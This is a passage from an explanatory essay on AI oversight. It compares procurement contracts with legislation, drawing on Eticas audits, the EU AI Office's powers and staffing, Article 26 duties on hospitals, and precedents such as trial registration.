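Supporters of purchasing rules reply that the alternative to a contract is often no rule at all. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments from the past decade of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, has carried out many evaluations in these regions. No law required them, and each took place because a development bank or similar funder chose to pay for it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding, and they say the same condition would work in a purchasing contract. Eticas would probably get some of that work, but its record shows that evaluation can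 happen without legislation.

An audit by Eticas shows the weakness of leaving evaluation to whoever is paying. It covered a model that scored 3.9 million children for a Latin American government's child-protection service. The advertised AUC was 94%, but at the score that triggered an alert, the model missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore recommend agreeing in the contract, before anyone knows the results, that the audit will be published.

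Governments can answer much of the objection about secrecy by debating purchasing rules in public. GSA did this when it asked for comments on its AI clause and then dropped the ban on refusals. But publishing a clause doesn't give the public a vote on it. Axios notes that without regulation, the Pentagon's contract requirements can become de facto rules well beyond the military. When a purchasing rule spreads that far, or determines something like when a government may watch its citizens, there is a strong case for putting it to a legislature.

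### What the AI Act adds

Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to deal directly with model developers, which few hospitals can do. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the Office can use in turn. It can demand documents about a general-purpose model, meaning one that many different products can build on. If the documents are not enough, or a panel of independent scientists raises an alarm, it can test the model and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the developer to fix the problem or take the model off the market.

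In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the Commission withdrew the model behind the chatbot in our example, both the hospital version and the free app would have to stop using it. Patients who were getting good advice from the chatbot would lose it, so the Commission will probably keep this power for extreme cases.

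The Commission can also fine developers far more than a hospital could recover. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million. If ignoring a duty saves that developer €20 million, a more than 1 in 15 chance of the maximum fine makes ignoring the duty unprofitable on average.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and "downstream providers", firms that build products on somebody else's model. If a developer won't explain a model update, a chatbot vendor that uses the model can now report the developer to the Office.

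The Act also puts duties on organisations that use high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital with such a system must give competent staff the authority to oversee it. The hospital must also monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the vendor and the regulator. Public bodies must not use a system that should be in the EU's database but isn't. They and private providers of public services must also assess how high-risk systems affect people's fundamental rights, according to VDE, a German engineering association.

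These duties would make some of the terms in a careful hospital's contract a legal minimum for every hospital. They are weaker than such a contract in one important way, because the hospital monitors the system according to the vendor's instructions. If the vendor only instructs it to check that the chatbot is online, the hospital could comply without reading any conversations. The article also doesn't require the hospital to run its own test before buying.

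### Where the Act is weak

None of the duties on hospitals applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines were not ready. The delay was reasonable, because a company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But the delay means a hospital buying a triage chatbot in 2026 has to rely largely on its own contract and on older laws, such as those on medical devices.

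The AI Office is also short of people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers took effect. If evaluating one model properly took four people three months, the unit could evaluate at most 36 models a year, even if it did nothing else. Gray Swan's public tracker already covers 78. Christoph cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A large hospital buyer that shared its test results could save the Office some work, especially on subjects such as suicide, where the hospital has clinicians and the Office may not.

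The Office has so few evaluators that it has to rely heavily on what developers write about themselves. It therefore faces the same problem as a city reading a vendor's FactSheet, although it can fine a developer for misleading answers. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice can expect more trust and fewer requests for information than those that haven't. This saves staff time, but a company that signs the code and then breaks its promises about how it works benefits from the lighter checks until somebody notices.

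A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with developers (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). Christoph notes that the Commission's first cases under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in their first year, but that platforms took the law more seriously once the cases began. The AI Act could follow the same pattern. Until the Commission fines somebody, though, developers have to guess whether the chance of a fine is closer to 1 in 15 or 1 in 1,000.

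Even a specific law already in force can achieve little. New York City requires employers that use certain AI hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered have published one. They also criticise the law for relying on overall averages, because a tool can have acceptable averages and still treat a particular group badly at a particular stage of hiring.

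### Using law and purchasing together

A legal duty on buyers would help small hospitals bargain. In the earlier example, the $2 million fix was worthwhile for the vendor only if at least seven hospitals threatened to leave. If the law barred all 20 from using a chatbot that failed a set test, the vendor would risk losing $6 million a year in profit by refusing to make the fix, and nobody would have to organise the hospitals.

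British courts have already enforced a duty of this kind. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to check the software for bias. Abdulbari reads the ruling to mean that a vendor's assurance cannot replace a public body's own inquiry. A police force can now tell a secretive vendor that it needs evidence about bias to use the product lawfully, which is harder to refuse than a request with no legal backing. But such a duty has little effect if nobody enforces it, as English hospitals' missing safety cases show.

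The law can also make the statements in a contract more reliable. Suppose a hospital refuses bids that don't state how often the product fails with suicidal users. If the law imposes a large penalty for stating a false rate, the hospital no longer depends on a contract that caps the vendor's liability or on its own ability to sue. The False Claims Act imposes such penalties for false claims involving some federal spending. A legislature could do the same for false safety figures that a vendor gives to any hospital, whoever pays the bill.

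Finally, a condition set by buyers or funders can become law once it has proved workable. Medical journals set a similar condition for researchers who wanted to publish in them. In 2005, editors began refusing clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that registrations on the main American website tripled within two years. In 2007, Congress required many more trials to register and many of them to report their results.

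Trial registration requires researchers to name the outcome they will measure before they know the results, so they can't choose the most flattering one afterwards, as some AI vendors do. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a comparison of large, publicly funded heart trials in which the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% after. The comparison was small, and newer treatments may have had less room to improve on older ones. Still, a fall that large suggests some of the earlier successes came from choosing the outcome after seeing the results.

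A safety clause for chatbots could follow the same route. If 20 hospitals used it for two years and published the results, legislators would know what it cost, how many vendors could meet it and how often it raised false alarms. They could then apply it to free apps, whose users have no hospital to negotiate for them. They would first need to repeat the tests with those users, because a limit that worked for adults in a hospital's patient portal might be wrong for teenagers using a free app.
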